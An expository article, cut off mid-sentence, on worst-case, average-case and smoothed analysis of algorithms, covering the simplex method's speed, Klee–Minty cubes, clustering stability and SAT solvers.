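# Worst-Case and Adversary Models: When They Mislead About Real Difficulty and Risk

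## What does a worst-case model assume, and what are the alternatives?

Using a worst-case model means judging a method or a choice by the most damaging situation it could meet. Computer scientists use such models to measure how long an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem) may take, statisticians to choose between estimates, and security engineers to decide whether a system can withstand attack. People often picture the worst case as the work of an adversary, an imagined opponent who knows the method and picks the input, within stated limits, to do the most damage. In most applications nobody chooses inputs to cause harm, so the model's value depends on whether assuming an adversary still gives useful answers.

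Such a model is needed because one method is rarely faster than another on every input. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) illustrates this with two ways of sorting a list of n items. Merge sort takes time proportional to n log n whatever order the list starts in. Insertion sort takes time proportional to n if the list is already sorted, but n² in general. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, merge sort takes about 20 million steps, while insertion sort takes one million if the list is already sorted and a trillion in general. Since neither method is faster on every list, ranking them requires first reducing each method's running times across all lists to a single number.

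Suppose method A takes 10 seconds on every input, while method B takes 1 second on ordinary inputs and 100 seconds on bad ones. The same comparison applies if we measure money or errors instead of time.

### Four ways to score a method

Write cost(M, z) for the cost of method M on input z. The worst-case cost of M is its largest cost on any input of a given size:

worst(M) = max { cost(M, z) : z of size n }

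A scores 10 and B scores 100, so A is better in the worst case. The score doesn't depend on how often bad inputs occur, so B would still score 100 if only one input in a billion were bad.

Average-case cost needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution μ over the inputs. Multiply the cost on each input by its probability and add up:

average(M, μ) = Σ μ(z) × cost(M, z), summed over all inputs z

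If a fraction p of inputs is bad, A averages 10, while B averages (1 − p) × 1 + p × 100 = 1 + 99p. B has the lower average whenever p is below 1/11. With one bad input in 50, B averages 2.98, less than a third of A's average. But if the share of bad inputs later rises to one in five, B averages 20.8, and anyone who chose it on the old figures now has about twice the average they would have with A. Roughgarden writes in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* that averaging is well motivated when the analyst has a detailed and stable understanding of the distribution and does not need a general-purpose solution.

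*Distributional Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2020) gives an example of how the best rule for a set of assumed distributions can depend on their every detail. Prizes arrive one at a time, each drawn independently from its own known distribution, and a player must accept or reject each one immediately. The rule with the best average works backwards from the last prize to set a separate threshold for each stage, so it depends on all the distributions and their order. A simpler rule gives up some expected value but requires knowing much less about the distributions. It sets a single threshold so that there is a 50% chance that at least one prize reaches it, then takes the first prize that does. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that this rule earns, on average, at least half of what a prophet who foresaw every prize would earn.

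Some methods flip coins as they run, and for these there is a third score. Worst-case expected cost takes the maximum over inputs but averages over the method's own coin flips:

worst-expected(R) = max over z of E[cost(R, z)]

Here the adversary knows the method and picks the input, but cannot predict the random choices. Suppose B comes in 20 versions, and each bad input takes 100 units of work on exactly one version and 1 on each of the others. Any single version still has a worst case of 100. If a version is drawn at random for each input, the expected work on any bad input is (19 × 1 + 1 × 100) / 20 = 5.95, which is less than A's. The random draw keeps the chance of a slow run below 1 in 11 without any assumption about the inputs. The worst case is still 100, because an unlucky draw remains possible. In general, the gap between expected and worst-case work can be arbitrarily large. The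 University of Waterloo's *Definitions*, a set of course notes on randomised algorithms, gives a program that flips a coin at each step, does one unit of work on heads and stops on tails. Its expected work is 1 and its worst-case work is unbounded.

Regret, the fourth score, compares what one paid with what the best fixed alternative would have cost, judged in hindsight. If a person uses method mₜ on the input zₜ that arrives in round t, then

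regret = Σ cost(mₜ, zₜ) − min over m of Σ cost(m, zₜ), with both sums over all rounds t

For a single input the figures are these:

| Input | Cost of A | Cost of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Bad | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The largest regret is 9 for A and 90 for B, so a person who must choose one method and wants to minimize the largest regret also picks A. Using B with probability 1/11 and A otherwise does slightly better, with an expected regret of about 8.2 on either kind of input. Under worst-case cost, by contrast, any chance of using B makes the score worse.

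The choice of benchmark matters more over many rounds. On 100 inputs of which five are bad, A costs 1,000 in total and B costs 595, so always using A has a regret of 405 relative to always using B. Choosing the better method for each input with perfect foresight would cost only 145. No algorithm can match that standard against an adversary, but Roughgarden notes that some can compete with the best fixed action. He adds that if the inputs come independently from one unknown distribution, the best policy is to repeat whichever method has the lowest expected cost, so an algorithm with low regret does almost as well as someone who knew the distribution from the start. In that case, a guarantee against an adversary also gives good average performance, without anyone having to specify the distribution.

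### The belief inside a worst-case choice

Worst-case and average-case analysis look like opposites, but the minimax theorem, due to John von Neumann, ties them together. Imagine a game in which one player picks a method, possibly by a coin flip, and an opponent picks a distribution over inputs. If the chooser has to move first, the opponent can respond with the most damaging distribution. If the opponent has to move first, the chooser can respond with the method best suited to it. The theorem says that when the methods and inputs are finite in number and both players may randomise, the order makes no difference to the expected cost:

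min over R of max over μ of average(R, μ) = max over μ of min over R of average(R, μ)

The distribution that achieves the maximum on the right is the least favourable one, meaning the one whose best response performs worst. Kempthorne (2016) explains in *Minimax Procedures* that, in statistics, the choice with the smallest worst case is also the best average-case choice for that distribution.

In the A/B example, the opponent announces p, the probability of a bad input, and the chooser's lowest possible average is the smaller of 10 and 1 + 99p. This rises with p until p reaches 1/11, then stays at 10. Every distribution in which at least one input in 11 is bad is therefore least favourable, and A is a best response to all of them. Someone who picks A because of its worst case makes the same choice as someone who minimises the average and believes that at least one input in 11 is bad. If only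 one in a thousand recorded inputs is bad, that belief is badly wrong, and B would have averaged about 1.1.

Nobody has to hold the belief consciously. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Least-favourable distribution*, people in practical work usually want protection against the largest loss and do not adopt the least favourable distribution as their own view. The statistician Abraham Wald, who built a general theory of decisions on this game, was also cautious about treating Nature as an opponent. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he conceded that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the experimenter's risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature did, since Nature's choice is unknown. This modest defence weakens as soon as there is some evidence about Nature's choice.

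An estimation problem in Kempthorne's notes shows how much the implied belief can increase error. The task is to estimate the probability that a coin lands heads, and estimates are judged by their expected squared error. After 100 tosses, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is (heads + 5) / 110. This is equivalent to adding ten imaginary tosses, five of them heads, which amounts to assuming that the coin is probably close to fair. The expected squared error of this estimate is about 0.0021 for every coin. The plain proportion of heads has an error of 0.0025 for a fair coin but only 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The worst-case estimate therefore reduces the error by about a sixth for the fair coin but more than doubles it for the biased one. As the number of tosses grows, the advantage for a fair coin shrinks toward zero, and the plain proportion eventually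 has the smaller error for every other coin.

The implied belief also depends on how we measure error. If we divide the squared error by θ(1 − θ), where θ is the true probability of heads, the minimax estimate becomes the observed proportion of heads, and the least favourable distribution treats all values of θ as equally likely. This changes the implied belief without any new evidence about coins. The belief behind a worst-case choice therefore comes from the loss function and the list of allowed inputs, and there is no particular reason to expect it to match the world.

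### Between one average and every input

Once the belief is visible, a person can trim it. Instead of one distribution, or all of them, take a set S of distributions that seem plausible and score each method by its worst average within the set:

hybrid(M) = max over μ in S of average(M, μ)

If the set S contains only one distribution, the score is the average-case cost. If S contains every distribution, the score is the worst-case cost, because the adversary can put all the probability on the most damaging input. Someone who is confident only that at most one input in 25 is bad would score B at 4.96 and choose it, without naming an exact rate. Statisticians call this approach Γ-minimax, with Γ standing for the set. Grünwald and Dawid (2004) work out its mathematics in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* and warn that "like all minimax approaches"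 it has problems of its own. An obvious one is that someone must choose which distributions to include, and those at the edge of the set determine the result.

Another compromise uses a prediction about the specific input. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher, 2020) describes algorithms that take advice from machine learning. They aim for near-optimal performance when the advice is good and ordinary worst-case performance when it is badly wrong. Suppose the figures for A and B are running times in seconds, and a predictor labels an input ordinary. One can start B, stop it if it has not finished after 10 seconds, and then run A. This takes 1 second if the label is correct and 20 seconds if it is wrong, which is twice A's guarantee but far less than 100.

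### What the guarantee buys, and what the bound predicts

When a good worst-case guarantee is achievable, it is hard to improve on. It holds for every input, so the user doesn't need to know which inputs will come or whether they will change. Roughgarden's example is the default sorting routine of a programming language, whose designers cannot know what lists it will sort. Worst-case guarantees are also often easier to prove than statements about averages, and many basic problems have algorithms that run in close to linear time on every input.

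Roughgarden identifies three goals for the analysis of algorithms and assesses how well worst-case analysis meets each. One goal is to predict performance, which worst-case analysis does accurately only when an algorithm's running time varies little between inputs of the same size. Merge sort meets this condition, as does method A. For many more complex problems, the predictions are far too pessimistic. The most famous example is the simplex method, a standard technique for planning and allocation problems, which is fast in practice even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

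He gives worst-case analysis a middling grade for ranking methods, because it ranks them well on some important problems and badly on others. One example of a bad ranking involves the cache, a small fast memory that holds k blocks of data. When a new block arrives, a rule must decide which one to discard. Against any deterministic rule, an adversary can keep requesting a block that is missing from the cache, so every such rule has a worst-case failure rate of 100%. Someone who knew the future would fail on at most one in k of the same requests. The analysis therefore gives the same score to discarding the least recently used block and discarding the one that arrived first, although the former usually works better in practice.

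The problem here is which inputs the model allows. Real programs tend to request the same blocks again soon. Albers and colleagues showed in 2005 that in the worst case among only sequences with that property, the least-recently-used rule is optimal and the first-in, first-out rule sometimes is not. If any n consecutive requests touch at most about √n distinct blocks, a cache of 10,000 blocks misses on no more than about 1% of requests.

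Roughgarden's third and highest grade is for inspiring new methods. Over more than half a century, researchers trying to improve worst-case performance have produced thousands of algorithms. Many are useful in practice, so improving the worst case can be a worthwhile goal even if worst-case analysis predicts actual performance poorly.

These grades mix two separate questions. The first is whether a worst-case guarantee is worth having, which depends on what must be given up to get it and what is at stake. A takes 9 units longer than B on every ordinary input, but choosing A may be worthwhile if taking 100 units would mean a missed deadline in a braking system, even if no bad input ever arrives. The second question is whether a worst-case bound predicts what will happen, which depends on the inputs that actually occur. The bound of 100 on B is correct, but it is a very poor forecast if one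 input in a million is bad. Roughgarden calls the implicit data model "Murphy's Law" and a "rather paranoid and incoherent" way to think about a problem outside security. This criticism concerns the second question, so a person can fully accept it and still choose the guarantee.

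## Why is the simplex method fast when its worst case is exponential?

George Dantzig invented the simplex method in the 1940s to solve linear programs, in which someone must choose numbers that make one weighted sum as large as possible while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Suppose a workshop earns 3 on each table and 2 on each chair, and can make at most four items a day, of which at most three can be tables. With x tables and y chairs, its linear program is

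maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The general form, with d variables and n constraints, is

maximise cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b

Here c holds the weights in the objective, each row of the matrix A holds the weights in one constraint, and b holds the limits.

### From corner to corner

The workshop's allowed choices fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4). Because the objective is a weighted sum, at least one corner achieves the best possible value. The simplex method starts at a corner, moves along an edge that improves the objective, and stops when no edge does. From (0, 0), where the workshop earns nothing, it can move to (3, 0), which earns 9, and then to (3, 1), which earns 11, the maximum. The region has no dents, so a corner with no better neighbour is the best overall.

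Each move is a pivot, and researchers usually count pivots as a stand-in for running time. When several edges lead upwards, a pivot rule determines which to take. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* (2025) defines three classical rules. Dantzig's rule takes the variable with the largest gain per unit, Bland's rule takes the improving variable with the lowest index, and the largest-increase rule takes the move with the largest total gain. The steepest-edge rule, the usual choice in modern software, takes the edge with the largest gain per unit of distance travelled.

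*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that people have used the method since early 1948, and that the number of pivots it needs in practice has grown roughly in proportion to the number of variables and constraints. According to Roughgarden, the method routinely solves programs with millions of both.

### The Klee–Minty cube

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published a family of linear programs on which the method takes exponentially many steps. The idea is to squash a cube slightly, so that a route through every corner climbs all the way. Start with two variables:

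maximise x₂ subject to 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁/4 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − x₁/4

As we go round the four corners from (0, 0), x₂ rises from 0 to 1/4, then 3/4, then 1. We can add a third variable, with x₂/4 ≤ x₃ ≤ 1 − x₂/4, and maximise x₃ instead. A climbing route can follow the old path along the floor of the new shape, cross to the ceiling, and follow the old path backwards. On this route x₃ rises through the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Each extra variable doubles the number of steps and adds one, so with n variables the route has 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

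*U-Examples* (2026), a collection of worst-case instances for optimisation algorithms, gives a scaled version of the cube on which Dantzig's rule takes exactly this many pivots. With 50 variables that is about 1.13 × 10¹⁵ pivots, which would take a computer doing a million pivots a second about 36 years.

A single edge joins the start to the best corner, so the shape does not force the long route. The steepest-edge and largest-increase rules take that edge immediately. With 12 variables, Dantzig's rule needs 4,095 pivots, Bland's rule needs 465, and picking an improving edge at random needs about 20 on average. Rescaling each constraint beforehand so that its vector of weights has length 1 cuts the count for Dantzig's rule to 23. This does not change which points the program allows, so the bad case depends on the units as well as on the pivot rule.

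Switching rules doesn't remove the worst case, though, because researchers have found bad linear programs for almost every major pivot rule. *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules* covers every fixed rule without memory that uses only how many variables would improve the objective and how they rank by index, gain per unit and total gain. For each such rule, there are programs with N non-zero entries on which the number of pivots grows at least as fast as 2^√N. The fastest simplex method known in the worst case chooses its pivots partly at random, and its bound of 2^O(√(d log(1 + n/d))) expected pivots still grows faster than any polynomial.

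Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, from 1979, has a far better worst case than simplex. It keeps a stretched ball around the possible solutions and repeatedly cuts away a part that cannot contain the answer. Its worst-case running time is polynomial in n, d and the number of bits needed to write the program down, but Roughgarden notes that it is not competitive in practice. Interior-point methods, which followed five years later and travel through the inside of the region, also have a polynomial worst case, and they do compete with simplex. The search for a better worst case therefore did eventually produce useful software.

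Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on 24 November 2026. The number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in n and d, however many digits the data have. This settles a famous question about the worst case, but the history of the ellipsoid method is a reason not to assume the algorithm is fast in practice.

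### Why random programs explained little

During the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians studied the average number of pivots over random linear programs. Karl Heinz Borgwardt drew the rows of A from a distribution that favours no direction. Stephen Smale drew the objective and the limits together from such a distribution. Mordecai Haimovich kept the numbers in A and b fixed and tossed a coin to make each constraint "at most" or "at least". In models like these, the average number of pivots is polynomial. When the entries of A are Gaussian (drawn from a bell curve), the average length of the path Borgwardt studied is proportional to d^(3/2) √(log n).

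Borgwardt's average is much closer to experience than 2ⁿ, yet few people accepted it as an explanation. Real programs describe things like factories, delivery routes or budgets, so they have recognisable structure that a matrix of independent random numbers lacks. They occupy a tiny part of the space, so an average over random matrices is almost no evidence about them. Bach and Huiberts point out that the region close to any one program holds an exponentially small fraction of the probability in Borgwardt's model, so the average would hardly change even if every program in that region were slow.

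### Adding noise to the adversary's program

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a compromise in 2001, set out in full in Spielman and Teng (2008), *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. An adversary chooses the program, small random noise disturbs it, and the analyst measures the expected running time. For the simplex method the procedure has four steps:

1. The adversary picks A, b and c. Each row of A, taken together with its limit in b, must have length at most 1, because otherwise the adversary could make the numbers so large that the noise would not matter.
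2. Every entry of A and b receives its own Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Call the noise Â and b̂.
3. The analyst calculates the expected number of pivots on the disturbed program.
4. The smoothed cost is the largest such expectation over all the adversary's choices.

In symbols,

smoothed(n, d, σ) = max over A, b, c of E[pivots needed to maximise cᵀx subject to (A + Â)x ≤ b + b̂]

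This is a case of the hybrid score from the previous section. The set S contains one cloud of programs around each program the adversary could pick, and σ sets the width of the clouds. The score approaches the worst case as σ shrinks to zero, and approaches Borgwardt's average when σ is large, because the noise then outweighs the adversary's choice. Once σ exceeds 1/√d, a typical row contains more noise than structure, so the interesting results concern small σ.

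In a shorter paper with the same title, Spielman and Teng explain that a good smoothed bound means the algorithm performs well on almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood. Linear programs that the simplex method solves slowly may exist, but they cannot fill a neighbourhood. The usual interpretation is that they depend on a precise arrangement of numbers, which a slight change destroys. Researchers have since applied smoothed analysis to other methods that work well in practice despite bad worst cases, including a standard algorithm for grouping data points, and to adversaries in online learning.

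To bound the number of pivots, Spielman and Teng used the shadow vertex rule. It starts with an artificial objective for which the first corner is already optimal, then gradually turns that objective into the real one, moving to a new corner whenever the optimum changes. Projecting the region onto the plane containing the two objectives gives a polygon, called the shadow. The path follows the shadow's boundary, so the number of corners on the shadow limits the number of pivots. Spielman and Teng therefore needed to bound the average number of corners on the shadow of a noisy region.

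Spielman and Teng's first bound was σ⁻³⁰ d⁵⁵ n⁸⁶ pivots, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 variables, n = 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01, that is 10⁴²⁸ pivots, although a program of that size has fewer than 10¹⁴⁰ candidate corners. The bound was useless as a forecast, but it mattered because it was polynomial. Much of the excess came from turning the shadow bound into a complete algorithm. The shadow bound grew as σ⁻⁶, but the algorithm had to apply it at a noise level of order σ⁵, which produced the exponent of 30.

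Amit Deshpande and Spielman improved the dependence on the noise in 2005, and Roman Vershynin reduced the dependence on n to a power of log n in 2009. Dadush and Huiberts (2017), in *A Friendly Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, combined the advantages of both. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2022), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, lowered the power of 1/σ to 3/2, and Bach and Huiberts lowered it to 1/2 in April 2025. The table gives the dominant term of each shadow bound for small σ, without constant factors.

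| Work | Expected corners on the shadow |
|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ⁻⁶ d³ n |
| Deshpande and Spielman | σ⁻² d n² log n |
| Vershynin | σ⁻⁴ d³ |
| Dadush and Huiberts | σ⁻² d² √(log n) |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) |

The last improvement came from changing the algorithm. If the plane of the shadow lines up badly with the region, the shadow can have very many corners. Earlier proofs relied on the noise in the data to prevent this, which added extra powers of 1/σ to their bounds. Bach and Huiberts choose the artificial objective at random, so the algorithm itself supplies that part of the randomness. In the example above, the main term of their bound is about 10⁸.

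They also proved that the power of 1/σ cannot be reduced further. For some programs, even after the noise is added, every route between certain corners has at least about σ^(−1/2) d^(1/2) steps, up to a logarithmic factor in σ, so the bound holds for every pivot rule. The upper and lower bounds have the same power of σ but different powers of d. The programs behind the lower bound also have about (4/σ)^d constraints, which is 64 million for three variables and σ = 0.01.

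### Real programs are not noisy programs

By 2025, researchers had nearly settled how the number of steps depends on σ. In October of that year, Bach, Huiberts and two other researchers argued in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025) that the theory still did not explain why the simplex method is fast. They accept the theorems but object to the model of the inputs.

The first objection is that Gaussian noise removes the zeros found in real programs. In most real programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in A are non-zero, because each constraint involves only a few of the variables. A program with 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints has a million entries, of which perhaps a few hundred are non-zero. Adding Gaussian noise makes all million non-zero. Programs with any zeros therefore have probability zero in the smoothed model, so a theorem about almost every program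 near a real one might not apply to the real one itself.

Spielman and Teng had noticed this weakness and suggested disturbing only the non-zero entries. But the Klee–Minty construction still works if we replace the 1/4 in the constraints with any number between 0 and 1/2, even a different number in each constraint. Small random changes to the non-zero entries therefore leave the long path in place, and Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps. This rules out a general theorem for sparse noise that covers every pivot rule, though a better rule, such as steepest edge, could still be fast under the same noise.

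A second objection is that the smoothed bounds improve as the noise grows. With a factor of σ^(−1/2), a hundred times more noise cuts the bound on pivots to a tenth. But software manuals advise users to enter data as precisely as possible, using whole numbers where possible, because rounding can make a solver slower and less reliable. An upper bound that falls as σ grows doesn't imply that real running times fall too. The theory also assumes exact arithmetic, so it leaves out the numerical trouble that rounding causes. Still, the mismatch counts against reading σ as a model of rounding error.

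σ could instead represent measurement error, since much real data is uncertain, but Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in PILOT4, a standard test program. One of its constraints has coefficients such as −15.79081 and 717.562256, which look like uncertain measurements. If each coefficient of this kind changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution violates the constraint by an average of 150% of its limit, or about 35 against a limit of about 23. Changes of 0.1% can add up to 35 only if the absolute values of the terms total at least 35,000 and the terms almost cancel. The coefficients must therefore be related in ways that independent noise destroys, and the changed program no longer describes what its author was modelling.

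Smoothed analysis is still informative about dense programs, where it proves that slow cases are isolated. As an explanation of the simplex method's speed in practice, it has a milder form of the problem that Borgwardt's average had. The programs it averages over are numerically close to a real program, but almost all of them lack the structure that real programs share.

### Modelling the program and the software

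Bach and colleagues propose by-the-book analysis, in which the researcher first finds out how people implement an algorithm and what inputs they give it, then turns those observations into assumptions, and only then proves a bound. The order matters because otherwise a researcher can easily prove a theorem in terms of a convenient quantity and look afterwards for reasons to think the quantity is small.

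For the simplex method they read the source code of two open solvers, Google's Glop and HiGHS, and the manuals of two commercial ones, Gurobi and MOSEK. They also interviewed developers. Three features that textbook descriptions usually omit turned out to be important:

- **Tolerances.** Solvers accept an answer that breaks a constraint slightly, typically by up to 10⁻⁶. They treat possible improvements below a similar threshold as zero.
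- **Perturbations.** Solvers often add small random amounts to the limits or the objective, usually of about the same size as the tolerance. Developers report that larger perturbations help when the method stalls.
- **Scaling.** Manuals ask users to choose units that avoid very large and very small numbers. Gurobi's recommends non-zero coefficients between 10⁻³ and 10⁶.

The Klee–Minty cube shows why a solver's tolerance might matter. In the version with 1/4 in its constraints and 50 variables, the first step of the long route raises the objective by 1/4⁴⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. A solver that ignores rates of improvement below a millionth would not take that step.

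In their model, the algorithm adds random amounts to the limits b and leaves A alone, so every zero stays zero. It follows the shadow vertex rule from a randomly chosen objective and stops when the answer is correct within the tolerances. The expected number of pivots is at most

O( d^1.5 ln(n) × √( (M / feasTol) × ln( dκN ln(n) / (feasTol × optTol) ) ) )

The tolerance for violating a constraint is feasTol, and the tolerance for missing the best objective is optTol. M is the mean width of the region, which is the distance between its two extremes in a given direction, averaged over random directions. N limits the size of the objective, and κ measures how strongly the equations that fix a corner can magnify small errors. N and κ appear only inside a logarithm, so even very large values add little.

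The proof depends on most pivots making noticeable progress. Shifting the limits at random makes it unlikely that a corner lies extremely close to a constraint it doesn't touch. The random starting objective has a similar effect on the directions in which each corner is optimal. Most pivots must then either cover some distance across the region or turn the objective by a noticeable amount. Because the total distance and turning are limited, so is the number of pivots. This also resolves the puzzle about noise, since the solver adds the helpful randomness to the limits, within an error the user has agreed to accept, while noise in A changes the problem.

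The bound is still far from an accurate prediction of running time. Bach and colleagues suggest 1,000 as a reasonable value for M, 10⁻⁶ for both tolerances and 10⁹ for N. With these values, the main part of their bound, including its constants, gives about 6 × 10¹¹ pivots for 100 variables and 1,000 constraints. That is far below the 10³⁰ of a Klee–Minty cube with 100 variables, but a real solver would probably need thousands at most. The bound also grows as d^1.5, while growth in practice is nearly linear. Under the bound, changing the tolerance by a factor of 100 could change the running time by a factor of 10, but Bach and colleagues know of no report of this effect.

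Some of the assumptions are only partly realistic. The analysis requires exact arithmetic and a single perturbation at the start, whereas real solvers adjust their perturbations as they run. Solvers rarely use the shadow vertex rule, and nobody yet has the mathematical tools to prove a similar result for steepest edge. Solvers also differ in how they perturb problems. Glop does not perturb the objective by default, while HiGHS initially perturbs the objective but not the limits.

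The evidence on mean width is mixed. Most of the usable programs in MIPLIB 2017, a modern test collection, were narrower than a unit cube with many variables would suggest. In the older NETLIB collection, six of the 58 usable programs had widths above a million. The researchers suspect that poor scaling explains these large widths, but they did not test this, and they measured the programs before the automatic rescaling a solver would do.

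### What exact corners leave out

A result from November 2026 strengthens the case for including the software in the model. Any simplex method that walks from corner to corner needs at least as many steps as the shortest route along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that this shortest route never exceeds some polynomial in n and d. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the conjecture is false, together with the new algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts concludes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that no simplex method visiting only exact corners can run in polynomial time in the worst case. A better pivot rule finds a short route on the Klee–Minty cube, but it cannot help on the counterexamples to the conjecture because they have no short route.

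She sees little practical relevance in the bad cases, the smallest of which apparently has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. Real solvers, with what she calls their "dark floating-point magic", don't restrict themselves to exact corners. Polynomial bounds become possible again if a method may shift the limits slightly. Jonathan Kelner and Spielman used a related technique in 2006 to obtain a randomised, simplex-like algorithm. According to *Tighter Bounds for the Randomized Polynomial-Time Simplex Algorithm for Linear Programming* (2025), its running time is polynomial but depends on the number of bits in the input. Small perturbations therefore provably make the method faster in the worst case, though many people had regarded them as a programmer's safeguard against getting stuck.

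The Klee–Minty cube and random matrices are poor guides to how fast the simplex method will be on a new kind of problem, since the new programs will probably resemble neither. The by-the-book bound at least depends on things a user can check, such as the solver's tolerances, the units of the data and the width of the region. Nobody has yet shown that programs with wide regions take longer to solve, and testing this on real programs would be a good way to find out how much of the method's speed the by-the-book analysis explains.

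## If a problem is hard in the worst case, are the instances people meet hard?

One method is slow on the Klee–Minty cube, but other methods solve the same problem in polynomial time. For many other problems, nobody knows a method that is fast on every input, and the usual evidence that none exists is a proof that the problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a computer can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for all of NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. This is the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, where P is the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

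If P ≠ NP, every correct algorithm for an NP-hard problem is slow on infinitely many inputs. This doesn't make any particular input hard, since a program that prints the right answer to that one input is fast. The slow inputs can also be rare. For example, we can take any NP-hard problem, attach n extra bits to each input of length n, and make the answer "no" unless all the extra bits are zero. The new problem is still NP-hard, but only one input in 2ⁿ requires more than checking the extra bits.

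Vardi argues in *Lost in Math?* that an exponential lower bound shows that some instances are hard, but not whether they matter in practice. Students used to learn that they could give up once they had proved a problem NP-complete (NP-hard and also in NP). Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that such a proof is now a starting point for trying other approaches, because good tools exist for many practical instances.

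### Is clustering hard only when it doesn't matter?

Clustering means sorting data points into groups of similar ones. In the k-means version, the goal is to choose k centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Finding the best centres is NP-hard, even for two groups if each point has many coordinates. Most people use Lloyd's algorithm, which starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Roughgarden notes that this algorithm and its variants regularly find the groups that people consider correct.

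Lloyd's algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best grouping. For four points at the corners of a rectangle 10 wide and 1 high, the best two groups are the left and right pairs, where the squared distances from the points to their group's centre add up to 1. If the starting centres are at the midpoints of the two long sides, the algorithm pairs the points along those sides and stops immediately with a total of 100. People usually run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest total.

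One explanation for its success is that clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter. If the slow instances look like shapeless clouds of points, nobody needs their best clustering. Proving this requires a definition of data with meaningful groups. Yonatan Bilu and Nathan Linial proposed one, originally for the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. An instance is γ-perturbation stable if multiplying each distance (or weight) by its own factor between 1 and γ never changes the best solution. With γ = 2, for example, doubling any subset of the distances leaves the best grouping unchanged.

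For 2-stable instances, polynomial-time algorithms find the best clustering under k-means, k-median (which adds up plain distances) and k-center (which minimises the largest distance). When the centres must be data points, every point in a 2-stable instance is less than half as far from its own centre as from any other centre. This is because doubling every distance inside one group changes neither that group's best centre nor its distances to other groups. The best grouping must also stay the same, so each point in the group must still be closer to its own centre than to any other after the doubling.

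By the triangle inequality, each point is therefore closer to its own centre than to any point in another group. This makes every group a connected piece of the shortest tree linking all the points, so removing the right k − 1 links separates the groups. The algorithm builds this tree, then uses dynamic programming to find the links to remove, combining the best solutions for smaller parts of the tree into the best solution for the whole.

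Shai Ben-David objected in 2015 that results of this kind don't establish the slogan, because they need conditions that realistic data can't be expected to meet. For example, suppose two groups lie along a line with centres at 0 and 9. Under 2-stability, the left group cannot extend beyond 3 and the right group cannot start before 6, so the middle third must be empty. If each group follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, about one point in 740 falls in the middle third. A sample of 10,000 points would contain about 13 of them and would not be 2-stable, even though anyone looking at a plot would see two groups.

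The condition is much harder to meet when each point has more measurements. If each point has 300 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, it typically lies about √300 ≈ 17 from the centre of its own group. For it to be twice as far from the other centre as from its own, the centres must be at least 30 apart. But a separation of 9 would be enough to tell the groups apart almost perfectly if one knew the direction from one centre to the other.

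There is little room to weaken the condition. Shalev Ben-David and Lev Reyzin showed in 2012 that k-median becomes NP-hard again if points need only be, for example, 1.99 times closer to their own centre than to any other. They also found that at a factor of about 3.7, every point is closer to all members of its own group than to any point outside it, which makes clustering trivial. Roughgarden points out that many of the results extend to a more realistic definition, which allows small perturbations to change the best solution slightly. That definition covers 13 stray points in 10,000, but not the 300-coordinate case, where the typical point violates the condition.

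Even when data meet the condition, users rarely know that the theorem applies, because stability is difficult to check on a given data set. The theorem also doesn't explain the success of Lloyd's algorithm, because it is about the tree algorithm. So we know that very well-separated data are easy to cluster, but we don't know whether meaningful data generally are.

### Why can solvers handle a million variables but not a thousand?

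Satisfiability, or SAT, is the best-known NP-complete problem. The input is a formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. In 3-SAT each clause has three entries. Engineers translate questions about chips and software into SAT, for example whether any input makes two circuit designs give different outputs. Modern solvers settle many such formulas with over a million variables.

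Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable at a time and works out which other values must follow. If this leads to a contradiction, it identifies the guesses responsible and adds a clause that stops it from trying that combination again elsewhere in the search. It then goes back to an earlier guess and continues. It also restarts occasionally, keeping the most useful clauses it has learned.

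The same programs struggle with random 3-SAT formulas of fewer than a thousand variables. In a random formula, each clause contains three variables picked at random, and a coin flip decides whether to negate each one. A clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so with n variables and m clauses the expected number of solutions is

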